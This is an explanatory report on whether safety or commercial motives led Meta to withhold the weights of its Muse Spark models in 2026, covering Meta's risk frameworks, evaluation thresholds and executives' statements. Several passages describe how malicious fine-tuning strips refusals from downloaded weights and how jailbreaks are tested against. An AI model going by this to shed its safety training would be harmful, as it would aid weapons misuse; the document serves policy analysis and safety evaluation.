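# Did safety concerns or competition lead Meta to withhold its most capable AI models' weights?

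## What Meta changed between 2025 and 2026

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also develops large language models, AI systems that answer questions, write text and code, and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer. For several years, unlike OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, it let almost anyone download its leading models. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark without publishing the model's files. Six months later it published the files of a later version.

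Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in July 2025 that safety would require the company to be careful about which models it gave away. Others have pointed to the money Meta was spending on AI and the rivals it was trying to catch. People disagree about which of these led Meta to withhold the weights.

### What weights are, and why nobody can recall them

A language model is a mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the model's output is good. Once training ends, those numbers are the model, and they fit in a file. Muse Glimmer, a small model that Meta released in August 2026, has 30 billion of them. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), a model of that size would normally need about 55 gigabytes of memory,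 but Meta's engineers cut this to under 20, partly by storing each weight in four bits. A home computer with one consumer graphics card can run it.

Developers offer models in two main ways. With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and people use the model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send it requests. Because every request passes through those servers, the developer can screen requests, block an account, change the model overnight or switch it off. With an open-weights model, the developer posts the weights for anyone to download, which Meta usually calls "open source".

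People who have the weights file can run the model without any connection to Meta, and they can also change it. Muse Spark Open, the version of Muse Spark that Meta published in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters, yet Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it on two Apple desktop computers. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post from the widely used machine-learning project PyTorch, covers software for training it further, either on examples of good answers or by rewarding good results. A law firm could use such tools to fit the model to its own documents, and someone else could use them to train away the model's refusals, a practice known as malicious fine-tuning.

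Some of Muse Spark's safeguards work only when Meta runs the model. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta's technical post for the April launch, attributes the model's refusals in areas such as biological and chemical weapons to filtered training data, safety training after the main training, and guardrails around the whole system. The guardrails run on Meta's servers, so a downloaded copy comes without them. The copy keeps the safety training, but further training can weaken it. Filtering is harder to undo because the model never studied the material, though a determined user can supply some of what Meta left out. Riley (2026) reported in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that Meta added more safety training while preparing the October release so that the model would remain safe without its guardrails.

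All of this matters more because Meta cannot take back a release. On the day Muse Spark Open came out, four platforms offered the weights for download, and every copy worked as well as the original and would keep working even if Meta deleted its own page. If a researcher found a dangerous ability a month later, Meta could publish a corrected version, but only people who wanted the correction would install it. Riley notes that the license forbids military and critical-infrastructure uses, and that a business with yearly revenue above $20 million must strike its own deal with Meta before charging customers for hosted access to the model. Those terms give Meta grounds to sue but have no technical effect on copies people have already downloaded.

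Meta can release a model's weights at any time, but it can't take them back afterward. A company worried about misuse has a reason to wait until it knows more. A company that hopes to charge for access also has a reason to wait, since it can never again be the only seller of a model it has given away. So the fact that a release is permanent doesn't by itself show which motive Meta had.

### From Llama to Muse

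Before Muse, Meta developed the Llama family of language models and published their weights by default. Llama models also ran the chatbots inside WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Meta's smart glasses until Meta began replacing them with Muse Spark, according to ARY News' *Muse Spark*. Meta released two models from the last Llama generation, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, in April 2025. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* describes weak benchmark results and accusations from inside the company that it had manipulated its scores. The two models scored 18 and 13 points at launch on an index of general ability compiled by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing service.

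Zuckerberg responded by rebuilding Meta's whole AI effort. In mid-2025 the company formed Meta Superintelligence Labs, headed by Alexandr Wang, Meta's Chief AI Officer. The lab's stated goal, quoted in Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), was to deliver "personal superintelligence for everyone". Fortune (2026) reported that Wang pursues longer-term research there while a separate unit continues product-focused development.

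The new lab spent nine months replacing the software and methods Meta used to train models. Meta said the new approach could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. The first result, Muse Spark, scored 52 on the same index, behind only one model each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. That made it a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in the world at the time. According to The Decoder, it was Meta's first frontier model and also its first model without open weights. Meta's motive is hard to determine in large part because it closed its weights just when it had a model that was both more dangerous to release and more valuable to sell.

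### Timeline

- **February 2025.** Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, its first policy on catastrophic risk from AI, with rules on when it would hold a model back.
- **July 30, 2025.** In a public memo on superintelligence, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it open-sourced, and gave safety as the reason.
- **April 8, 2026.** Meta released Muse Spark through its website and app, with a private API preview for selected users and no weights. It also introduced a revised risk policy, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework.
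- **July 9, 2026.** Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 and, as Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) sets out, opened a public preview of the Meta Model API, so that outside developers could build on the model for the first time.
- **August 10, 2026.** Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer under the permissive Apache 2.0 license, as Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, reported. Zuckerberg said the same day that developers would also get access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026).
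- **September 2, 2026.** Meta released Muse Spark 1.3. It had not decided whether to publish that model's weights but still planned to publish those of version 1.2, wrote Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.
- **October 12, 2026.** Meta launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, its most capable models to date. In Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) the company offered access through its API and its coding tool, Muse Code.
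- **October 15, 2026.** Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it had built from version 1.2.

Meta never presented the closure as permanent. In its April newsroom announcement, preserved in Brand Spur's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the company expressed a "hope to open-source future versions of the model". Wang spoke more firmly of "plans" to do so, and Zuckerberg wrote on Threads, Meta's social network, that the Muse family would include new open models.

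"Withholding" therefore covers several different acts. In October, Meta released the weights of version 1.2, not those of the April original, about two months after it shipped version 1.2 in August. In September, it made no promise to release the weights of version 1.3. When Muse Spark Open appeared, Meta was already selling a stronger model, which it had launched three days earlier. The reason for a two-month delay may not explain a decision to offer the best model only through an API.

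The order of events is weak evidence of Meta's motive. Zuckerberg's memo came more than eight months before Muse Spark and could be read as advance warning of that release. But the nine-month rebuild that Meta described in April 2026 must have begun around July 2025, within weeks of the memo. New leadership, heavier spending and public caution about open source all arrived that summer, and any of them could have come first in Zuckerberg's thinking.

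### Three explanations and three questions

The safety explanation is that Meta withheld the weights because it judged their release too dangerous. The commercial explanation is that Meta withheld them to protect its revenue, competitive position or investment, and used safety as a justification. The mixed explanation is that Meta acted from both motives, whether each was enough alone or both were needed.

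People arguing about these explanations often run together three questions that need different evidence.

Meta's leaders did cite safety, at least as a matter of general policy. Zuckerberg did so in July 2025, but his remark was about future models in general, so it doesn't establish that safety was Meta's stated reason for withholding a particular model in April 2026.

*Did Meta formally apply a risk threshold?* Under its framework, Meta gives each model a risk determination, a formal rating of how dangerous it is, and publishes it with the test results in a "preparedness report". The question is whether anyone rated the release of the weights and found the risk too high. A rating of Muse Spark as a service running on Meta's own machines would not answer that, and Meta said in April that the model fell within safe margins "given its deployment context".

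Meta also set the thresholds at issue itself. In August 2026 Zuckerberg said that Meta would let its independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases, according to Geo News' *Meta launches new AI model Muse Glimmer as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). According to two unnamed sources cited in the same report, the Trump administration would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests.

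The hardest question is whether the threshold or worries about misuse changed Meta's decision, because answering it requires knowing whether the company would have published Muse Spark's weights in April 2026 without them.

Answering yes to one of these questions does not mean the answer to the others is yes. Zuckerberg could have been sincere about safety even if the finance department had already settled the matter. Meta's testers could have rated the weights too risky to publish after the company had already decided to sell access, in which case the threshold applied but did not affect the decision. Or an informal worry, raised in a meeting but never written into a rating, might have stopped a release that every commercial consideration favored.

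The mixed explanation makes the cause even harder to identify. If fear of misuse and the wish to sell access were each enough to make Meta withhold the weights, removing either one alone would have changed nothing, so neither would seem to have made a difference, although both were real. If Meta instead needed both reasons to break with its open-source habit, removing either one would have led it to release the weights, and people on both sides of the argument could correctly call their factor decisive.

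## What Meta's risk framework says about releasing weights

In its Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025), Meta published in advance the conditions under which it would hold a model back, so outsiders can compare its decisions with its own rules. Meta adopted the framework in February 2025, in line with safety commitments it had signed the previous May. The text used here is version 1.1. Version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is dated April 7, 2026, one day before Muse Spark's launch.

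Both versions of Meta's risk framework describe how Meta rates a model's danger and what it must do at each rating. Neither forbids or requires releasing a model's weights. Under version 2, the result can depend on whether Meta plans to keep the weights on its servers or release them.

### How Meta arrives at a rating

Meta's framework starts with a list of disasters the company wants to prevent, which it calls catastrophic outcomes. An outcome is listed if it is plausible, devastating in scale, unachievable with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. One listed outcome is the spread of known chemical or biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill.

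For each outcome, Meta's staff, sometimes with outside experts, write threat scenarios describing how it could come about. In one, a small group with little training becomes able to carry out complex laboratory work. The staff then work out which abilities a model would need in order to help, and testers measure those abilities. Examples include doctoral-level skill in the relevant specialty and the ability to summarize technical papers for non-experts.

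They usually begin by testing a copy of the model that has no safeguards, to find out the most harm it could do. If quick tests raise concerns, they run slower ones. In an uplift study, for example, one group attempts a task with the new model while a control group has only textbooks, the internet and existing AI models.

Meta's cybersecurity rules are the most specific. Testers first give the model simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a weakly defended system to find a hidden piece of text. They score the model by pass@10, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A model that solves a challenge on 13% of independent attempts has a pass@10 of 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%. If a model reaches 75% in any category of challenge, Meta provisionally rates it high and does not deploy it until testers have finished a harder set. In that set, one complete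 break-in to a realistic corporate network without triggering an alarm can be enough to confirm the rating.

Two executives assign one of three ratings: critical, high, or moderate or lower. Engineers then add safeguards, and testers attack the protected model. The decision to deploy depends on the residual risk, which is the danger that remains.

A "high" rating therefore describes the model before safeguards and doesn't mean that Meta judged the finished product too dangerous to release. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) uses "high risk" in this sense. In the same passage, Meta says it was releasing the model because safeguards had reduced the residual risk to "moderate or lower".

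### How the thresholds changed

The wording in quotation marks below is Meta's label for each row.

| Rating | Version 1.1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | "Stop development." The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and safeguards cannot remove the risk in the planned form of deployment. | "Develop with Mitigations." Continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and safeguards cannot remove the risk. |
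| High | "Do not release." The model provides significant uplift toward a threat scenario but does not enable anyone to carry it out. | "Deploy with mitigations." Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. |
| Moderate (version 2: moderate or lower) | "Release." The model would not provide significant uplift. | "Deploy." The model has relevant abilities but could not substantially contribute to a threat scenario. |

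Both versions of Meta's framework allow the release of a high-risk model if safeguards reduce the risk enough, so the procedure changed less than the labels suggest. In version 1.1, the label for such models was "Do not release", but Meta was to add safeguards until the risk fell to moderate, and a leadership team could approve a release once it was satisfied with the residual risk. In version 2, Meta may deploy a high-risk model only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

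Version 2 did change the default, though. Under version 1.1, only a core research team had access to a high-rated model, and Meta wrote without qualification that it would not release such a model externally. Version 2 replaces that restriction with tighter controls on access to the weights and treats deployment with safeguards as the normal course. Meta lists this among the key revisions in its change log and notes that every threshold now allows the company to proceed if safeguards are sufficient.

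It is harder to tell whether Meta also changed how easily a model receives a high rating. In version 1.1, "significant uplift" meant that the model significantly improved someone's performance on the key tasks behind an attack. In version 2, a model "substantially contributes" if it is a material factor in the outcome. Neither definition includes a number, and Meta conceded in 2025 that evaluation science could not yet measure uplift definitively. Two careful testers could therefore disagree about which wording would give more models a high rating.

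Version 2 makes the critical rating easier to reach but its consequence milder. Under version 1.1, a model was critical only if a threat scenario would not occur without it, so Meta's model could avoid the rating if a competitor already offered one that could do the same thing. Version 2 keeps a uniqueness test for deployment, but a model can now also be critical if it could substantially contribute to a disaster during development, for instance if someone steals its weights. Meta may now continue developing a critical model if it has brought the risk within acceptable levels.

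Even the old "Stop development" measure was closer to a pause. Meta would try safeguards and look for other obstacles between the threat scenario and the catastrophe. If it found one, it would add a scenario covering that obstacle and rate the model again, which could lower the model's risk rating to high.

Meta also extended the rules to more models. The glossary of version 1.1 defined frontier AI as models that exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones, although the introduction referred to models that "match or exceed" them. Muse Spark trailed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at its launch, so under the glossary's definition Meta could have argued that the framework didn't cover it. Version 2 instead covers any model that is reasonably likely to be more capable than Meta's earlier ones in any of the risk areas, and any model trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

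*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the April post in which Meta introduced version 2, called the new text "more rigorous". That is a fair description of the testing and reporting, since version 2 adds loss of human control over AI as a risk area and commits Meta to publishing preparedness reports. It is less accurate about what happens after a bad result, where Meta gave itself more room to proceed.

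### What Meta must do before it publishes weights

In version 1.1, Meta wrote that "we intend to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem". It tied this to the framework's processes, so it was not promising to release every model regardless of test results, but it did present open release as the expected course. Meta dropped that statement from version 2. It still argues there that openness helps people understand and trust AI, and it still counts shared weights as a benefit when they are "consistent with the processes set out in this Framework".

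The glossary changed in a similar way. In 2025 "full release" meant publishing the weights, and a model available only inside Meta's products was a "closed deployment". In 2026 Meta renamed the latter a "closed release" and listed it with "open release" among five forms of deployment. By the time Muse Spark came out, Meta no longer used terms that implied a model was fully released only if its weights were public.

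According to the April announcement, the same standards apply to open models, controlled API access and closed models. A model rated high risk has to reach moderate or lower residual risk however Meta offers it. The attacker that testers must consider depends on how the model is offered.

When assessing a closed model under its risk framework, Meta considers someone with API access who uses the best available jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around refusals. Meta must also consider malicious fine-tuning if it releases the weights or offers customers a service for retraining the model on its servers.

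If Meta is considering publishing a model's weights, testers must also train the model further in the dangerous subject being tested, to estimate how capable an attacker could make it. In cybersecurity, Meta rates a model's risk separately for each form of deployment, so the same model could be rated moderate as a hosted service and high as a download before anyone adds safeguards.

In version 1.1, Meta told testers to account for how it would release the model and how others might enhance its abilities, but the instructions did not explicitly mention an attacker who retrains a downloaded copy.

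In version 2, some safeguards depend on Meta's servers and so can't protect a downloaded copy. These include classifiers (separate programs that check requests and answers), strict rate limits, identity checks, logging and monitoring for abuse. Meta considers loss of control about equally probable under any kind of deployment, so the case for treating open weights differently rests mainly on the risks of weapons and cyberattacks.

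Version 2 gives one numerical example of adequate safeguards, based on BioTIER, a test of whether a model refuses requests for information that could support the development of biological weapons. For a model above moderate risk, Meta's criteria include safe responses or refusals at least 80% of the time, and 40% against a typical set of adversarial attacks. Meta calls these figures illustrative and says it may raise them if a model's abilities or the way it is deployed increase the risk.

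The second figure is low, since a model could give unsafe responses to 60% of the attacks and still meet it. Meta also requires strong evidence that the safeguards withstand attack, so passing BioTIER would not be enough on its own. Meta does not specify whether the "typical" set of attacks includes retraining. Its general instructions for open weights suggest that it should, because retraining is the attack that most distinguishes an open release from a closed one, and a test limited to clever prompts would leave it out.

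Testers may also consider the resources an attack would require, including access to computing power, restricted materials and laboratories. This can favor releasing the weights. For example, if only a well-funded group could retrain a very large model, Meta could argue that low-skilled attackers gain little from having its weights.

Meta must tighten access to the weights of any model rated high-risk, to prevent theft or tampering. Because Meta assigns that rating before accounting for safeguards, the requirement would apply even if safeguards later made the model acceptable to deploy. Version 2 does not explain how Meta would restrict access to weights that it then posts on the internet.

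Finally, approval for one form of deployment doesn't carry over to another. The framework requires Meta to promptly update a preparedness report when changed circumstances materially alter its earlier assessment, and gives a move from closed deployment to open release as an example. The finding of acceptable residual risk in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers only deployment within Meta AI, the company's assistant.

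### One model, two routes

Suppose Meta trains a model that, without safeguards, can coach a beginner through laboratory work that normally requires an expert. Testers conclude that it could substantially contribute to a biological weapons scenario, and executives rate it as high risk. Engineers train it to refuse dangerous requests. For the API, they also add classifiers that check every request and answer.

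The results below are invented, but the criteria come from version 2. The percentages are the share of safe responses on BioTIER.

| Test | Through the API | Published weights | Meta's illustrative criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 97% | 92% | 80% |
| Jailbreaks | 85% | 50% | 40% |
| After an attacker retrains the model | Not possible | 10% | 40%, if retraining counts as an attack |

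Some jailbreaks still work on the API version, but Meta can watch for them, block the accounts involved and improve the classifiers the next day. The executives judge the residual risk to be moderate or lower and approve the launch.

An attacker who downloads the model can run it without classifiers. The refusal training still works well enough against ordinary requests and jailbreaks that this version would also pass if testing stopped there. But when the testers retrain a copy on a small set of harmful examples, most of the refusals disappear, leaving something close to the unprotected model that was originally rated high risk. The residual risk is still high, and under version 2 Meta is not allowed to publish the weights.

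The API and downloadable versions began with the same model and the same rating. The threshold allowed the API but not the download because an attacker could not tamper with the API's safeguards.

Meta could make the open release acceptable in several ways. It could remove dangerous material from the training data, so that attackers could recover less of it by retraining the model. It could publish a less capable model. It could also show that few plausible attackers could afford the retraining, though that would be a judgment other experts might dispute.

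Suppose instead that even a retrained copy could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario. Meta could then publish the weights without breaching its thresholds, and if it still declined to, it would have to have another reason. Establishing that safety kept the weights private therefore requires a finding about the weights themselves that accounts for retraining, because a high rating for a closed model is not enough.

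### Who decides, and what else they may consider

Version 1.1 left the decision to an unnamed "leadership team". In version 2, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the rating. Under the passage on decisions, either of them may then ask for more tests, demand more safeguards or approve the deployment. A later passage on accountability requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment, and the director works under the Chief AI Officer's supervision.

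Wang, as Chief AI Officer, can therefore stop a release on safety grounds, but Wang also heads the lab and answers for whether its models succeed. Meta's internal governance staff review its risk practices, and its board oversees product and regulatory compliance. But version 2 doesn't require the board, or anyone outside the company, to approve an individual release. Employees can report violations of the framework anonymously, and those reports ultimately go to the governance staff and the same two executives.

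Under this arrangement, Meta could withhold weights out of sincere concern for safety or for commercial reasons that it describes as safety concerns. Meta adds a note to the threshold table's row for moderate or lower risk: "Final deployment decisions may also consider additional factors beyond those covered in this Framework." It does not list these factors, but revenue, competition, legal exposure and harms too small to count as catastrophic would all qualify. A moderate rating therefore permits Meta to deploy a model but leaves it free to withhold the weights for any other reason.

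Most of the testing also depends on the release plan. Meta says the planned deployment shapes its pre-release tests, and it requires the extra training in dangerous subjects only if it is considering publishing the weights or offering a retraining service. If executives decide early on, for commercial reasons, to sell access through an API, testers can do everything expected for a closed model without finding out whether the weights would pass. There would then be no test result, pass or fail, for releasing the weights.

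Version 2's detailed instructions for open weights depend on what Meta is considering, which the company decides for itself. That weakens the objection that Meta should have assessed open weights whatever its immediate plans were. The objection rests on Version 2's instruction to judge a model across "plausible" forms of deployment, which surely included open weights for a company that had published its leading models for years.

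### The framework's new name

Meta still used the title Advanced AI Scaling Framework in its July 9, 2026, report on Muse Spark 1.1. When it published the weights of Muse Spark Open on October 15, it cited a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" instead. The announcement says the model met that framework's thresholds for release, but doesn't state the thresholds or say whether Meta had changed its rules for open weights since April.

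Meta seems to have kept the basic method of version 2. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the model card for Muse Wonder, which Meta launched in the same week as Muse Spark Open. Meta could not rule out that the model reached the high threshold for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards. With safeguards, Meta judged the remaining risk moderate or lower. The card uses the same ratings and order of steps as version 2 and covers the same three risk areas.

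The details that matter most for open weights are less certain. Meta may have revised how testers treat retraining, or raised the BioTIER criteria. It may also have changed who sets the criteria, because Zuckerberg said in August that independent directors would approve the safety standards for releases. Version 2 is the right text for judging Meta's April decision. For the October release, it shows what Meta's standards were six months earlier, and they may have become stricter or looser since.

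## The case that safety drove the decision

The case for the safety explanation rests largely on statements by Zuckerberg and Wang. In 2024, two years before Muse Spark came out, Zuckerberg described the circumstances in which Meta would stop publishing weights. After the launch, Wang said that Muse Spark had set off warnings during development.

### Zuckerberg's condition in 2024

In April 2024, while Meta was still training the largest Llama 3 model, Zuckerberg defended open source on the Dwarkesh Podcast, but said that he hadn't committed to releasing everything Meta made and that Meta would consider each release individually. If a model showed "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and Meta felt that publishing it would be irresponsible, he said, "then we won't".

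Patel asked Zuckerberg what sort of change would give him pause, and Zuckerberg found that hard to answer in the abstract. He said any product can behave badly, and that Meta had spent a lot of time keeping Llama 2 from helping people commit violence. A bad behavior would give him pause if Meta couldn't mitigate it. He compared this with Meta's social networks, where staff had sorted harmful behavior into 18 or 19 categories and built AI systems to detect it, and he expected a similar taxonomy for language models in time. Ten months later Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, which lists catastrophic outcomes.

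Patel then raised the problem of malicious fine-tuning. He imagined a model that could look at a failed smallpox sample and explain what to change. Zuckerberg agreed it was an issue that people acting in bad faith would try to remove the safeguards.

He answered by pointing to another danger, that one institution could have far more powerful AI than everyone else. He said that someone who travelled back a year or two knowing about today's security holes could break into almost any system, and that a very intelligent AI might be in a similar position. Open-source software is a defense because an improvement made in one place spreads to banks, hospitals and governments. He hoped widely available AI would make the world's systems more secure in the same way. He returned to the theme in August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, where he called "balance of power" the foundation of safety.

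Patel asked whether Zuckerberg's main argument for openness applied to biological weapons. Zuckerberg said he didn't know that it applied to everything. He said developers could leave certain knowledge out of a model's training, but a sufficiently bad actor could still pose a risk if nobody had other AI to counter the threat. He was conceding that his argument might not cover biology, the risk Wang cited two years later.

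This early concession is good evidence that Zuckerberg was sincere. In 2024 Meta was giving away its leading models, so he had no closed model to justify, and the concession weakened the case he was making. If Meta's leaders had first mentioned biological misuse in 2026, when they had a valuable model to protect, the concern would have been much easier to dismiss as an excuse.

It is weaker evidence of what caused the 2026 decision. Zuckerberg set no capability threshold and left Meta to judge what was responsible, so almost any later refusal could have met his condition. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, wrote that Zuckerberg had left himself "some wiggle room".

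Safety wasn't Zuckerberg's only condition for open-sourcing a model. He told Patel that he favored open source partly because Meta would benefit from other people's innovations. The Decoder's *Why Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg is willing to give away a $10 billion AI model* described him as willing to open-source the model if it passed safety tests and everyone involved benefited. Meta could therefore have withheld a safe model later because publishing it no longer helped the company, without Zuckerberg contradicting himself.

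Zuckerberg made the case for openness more strongly in a July 2024 public letter, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes passages in which he argued that open-source AI would be safer than the alternatives. He wrote that as long as everyone had similar generations of models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to check bad actors with less.

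That letter fits poorly with the safety explanation. Muse Spark trailed three rivals' models at its launch. By the letter's reasoning, powerful institutions already had access to something at least as good, so publishing Muse Spark's weights should have been acceptable. Either Zuckerberg had changed his mind by then or he regarded some dangers as exceptions. Biology is a plausible exception. More computing power may help defenders find and fix software flaws, but it doesn't obviously stop someone from growing a pathogen.

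### The memo and the earnings call

Zuckerberg's memo *Personal Superintelligence*, which Meta published on July 30, 2025, is mostly about what AI beyond human ability could do for individuals. He wrote that Meta had begun to see its systems improve themselves, slowly for now, and that superintelligence was in sight.

In a few sentences about openness, he wrote that the world should share the benefits of superintelligence as broadly as possible. But he said it would also raise "novel safety concerns", so Meta would have to be rigorous about mitigating the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". In the next sentence he returned to the importance of empowering people as much as possible.

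Zuckerberg didn't say what the concerns were. Nolan included the possibility that AI would become a force for "replacing large swaths of society", but Zuckerberg used that phrase in a later passage about the purposes superintelligence might serve. That possibility would also be an odd reason to withhold weights, since a company can automate jobs just as well with a closed model.

On Meta's second-quarter earnings call the same day, Zuckerberg said in response to a question that his thinking hadn't particularly changed. Engadget quoted him as saying that Meta had always published some of its models and kept others back, and that he expected it to keep producing and sharing leading open models.

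He then gave two reasons for being selective. The first was that some models were becoming so big that they were "just not practical for a lot of other people to use", and Meta was wrestling with whether sharing them was helpful or was "primarily helping competitors". The second was that "as you approach real superintelligence", there was a different set of safety concerns, which Meta needed to take very seriously. He ended by repeating that Meta would remain a leader in open source and would continue to hold some things back.

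Meta had always kept some of its work private, but that work had not included its leading Llama models, so the claim that Meta had always been selective makes the later change sound smaller than it was.

Zuckerberg's candor about competitors makes him more believable on safety, though skeptics can point out that he mentioned competitors first. If he had been using safety as a cover for a competitive motive, he would hardly have told investors about that motive on the day he published the memo. He seems to have held both concerns. He described model size and competition as problems Meta already faced, and safety as a concern that would arise as it approached superintelligence.

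Taken literally, Zuckerberg's July 2025 statements urged caution about a more advanced kind of AI than Meta had, so they are a poor fit for Muse Spark, which Wang himself called an "appetizer". Zuckerberg's 2024 condition, a change in capability that brings dangers Meta can't mitigate, is a better precedent for withholding this model.

### What Wang said about Muse Spark

Wang gave his first interview about Muse Spark on May 13, 2026, five weeks after the launch, in the Core Memory podcast episode *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026). According to SuanNi's *Alexandr Wang on Meta*, a summary for AI developers, Wang said Muse Spark stayed closed because it had triggered safety checks in areas including biochemistry, cyber capabilities and loss of control.

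By the same account, Wang described safety as a non-negotiable baseline and said that decisions about open-sourcing would depend on rigorous security evaluations. One of his three principles for the lab was that technical voices should prevail over commercial and political pressure. If Meta Superintelligence Labs works that way, a warning from its testers could well have overridden a business plan. But Wang heads the lab, and outsiders have little means of checking his description.

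Loss of control is the area on Wang's list that least supports his explanation, because Meta's framework treats it as about equally likely however a model is deployed. A warning about loss of control would be a reason to fix or delay the model, but hardly a reason to withhold its weights while releasing the same model in the Meta AI app.

In June 2026 Wang put more emphasis on biological risk, though he said a number of other risks were also elevated. telecomlive's *Meta's highest paid employee Alexandr Wang 'admits' the company's previous AI policy didn't work* quotes him telling Bloomberg that the model "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training". The Star's *Meta AI chief sees opportunity in models' giving health advice* (2026) reported that he did not describe the biological concerns. He said Meta had mitigated them before release, and that the finding had helped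 inform the decision not to make the model open source.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* supports the factual part of this case. In it, Meta assessed the model's chemical and biological abilities as likely to reach the company's "high risk" category before safeguards.

The accounts differ on how much the finding mattered. SuanNi reports that Meta kept the model closed because of the safety checks, and telecomlive attributes the decision to risks that Meta could not safely contain in an open release. The Star reports only that the finding "helped inform" the decision, which would also be true if Meta had weighed revenue and competition. Choosing between the safety explanation and the mixed one therefore depends partly on which reporter best captured what Wang meant.

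Wang's quoted words describe what Meta found during training. The link between those findings and the decision to withhold the weights comes from the reporters' paraphrases. The Star's cautious version is probably the safest to rely on, since a reporter who heard Wang give safety as the sole reason would have had little cause to soften that claim.

Wang's reference to early training gives the safety explanation some support, because it means the warning arose before Meta settled the final form of the launch, or at least early enough to change it. Meta's first framework was also still in force, and its label for a high-risk model was "Do not release", so staff who expected a high rating would have had a written reason to doubt that they could publish the weights. But an early test of an unfinished model can't establish that the finished weights, after filtering and safety training, were still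 too dangerous to publish.

### The argument at its strongest

Meta's statements and releases since 2024 can be read as evidence that safety drove the decision. In 2024, when Meta had no closed model to defend, its chief executive said the company would stop publishing weights if a model posed dangers that Meta couldn't mitigate. He admitted that people could strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, and that wide access to AI might not protect anyone from biological weapons. In 2025 Meta wrote a policy for rating such dangers. It then published the weights of Llama 4, which was far less capable than Muse Spark. Muse Spark triggered a warning about biological risk, and Meta released it in a form that let the company control the safeguards.

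On this view, Meta withheld a model's weights for the first time with Muse Spark because it was the company's first frontier model, and so the first capable enough to trigger a rule that depends on capability. The argument also explains why Meta offered the model to the public while withholding the weights, and why it said at the launch that it hoped to open-source later versions. Meta would have had less reason to express that hope if it had given up on open source.

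The weakest part of the argument is the inference that the warning explains why Meta withheld the weights. Zuckerberg's test in 2024 was whether Meta could mitigate a danger, and Wang said that Meta had mitigated this one. The weights would still be too dangerous to publish only if the safeguards were likely to fail in a downloaded copy. That is quite plausible, but Wang is not reported to have said in either interview that testers had retrained a copy of Muse Spark and found it dangerous. Without such a result, the statements establish that Meta had a respectable safety reason to withhold the weights, but not that it would have published them otherwise, since a company that wanted to sell access would also have withheld them.

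### Which statements could apply to any model

| Date | Speaker and setting | Model | Danger | Test or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Zuckerberg, Dwarkesh Podcast | Future models | Biological weapons, after Patel raised them | Whether Meta could mitigate the danger |
| July 2025 | Zuckerberg, memo | None | "Novel safety concerns" | None |
| July 2025 | Zuckerberg, earnings call | None | Concerns on approaching superintelligence | None |
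| May 2026 | Wang, Core Memory | Muse Spark | Biochemistry, cyber capabilities, loss of control | Unspecified safety checks |
| June 2026 | Wang, Bloomberg | Muse Spark | Mainly biological risk | "High risk areas" in early training |

Wang's statements are more useful than the sentences about safety in Zuckerberg's memo, which any AI company could have published and no test result could have disproved. If Muse Spark had done badly at biological tasks, Meta's own results would have contradicted Wang. His phrase "high risk" is also close to the wording of Meta's framework, so he was probably referring to its rating system and not to general unease. But neither he nor Zuckerberg named a threshold for publishing weights or said by how much Muse Spark had missed it.

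Even Wang's claim may not be very specific to Muse Spark. According to telecomlive, he said rival labs were running into the same problem as their models grew. If so, the warning helps explain why Meta treated Muse Spark differently from Llama 4, but it doesn't distinguish Muse Spark from other leading models of 2026. Meta's rivals were already keeping their best models closed, which Nolan attributed mainly to fear of losing their competitive edge. The warning would then give all these companies a safety reason to do what most of them were already doing for business reasons.

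Wang also had an interest in how people saw the model, since he leads the lab that built it and saying that a model set off alarms implies that it is powerful. In Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI*, a Financial Times profile of Wang from June 2026, critics inside Meta argued that he had overplayed incremental progress. People familiar with the project said that Muse Spark reused some code and datasets associated with Llama 4, but according to SuanNi's summary of Wang's podcast interview, Meta built it from scratch. Meta's preparedness report still supports his account of the biological warning. However, the report's stated finding, that Meta could release Muse Spark inside Meta AI, offers no comparable support for his claim that the warning influenced the decision.

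## The case that competition and cost drove the decision

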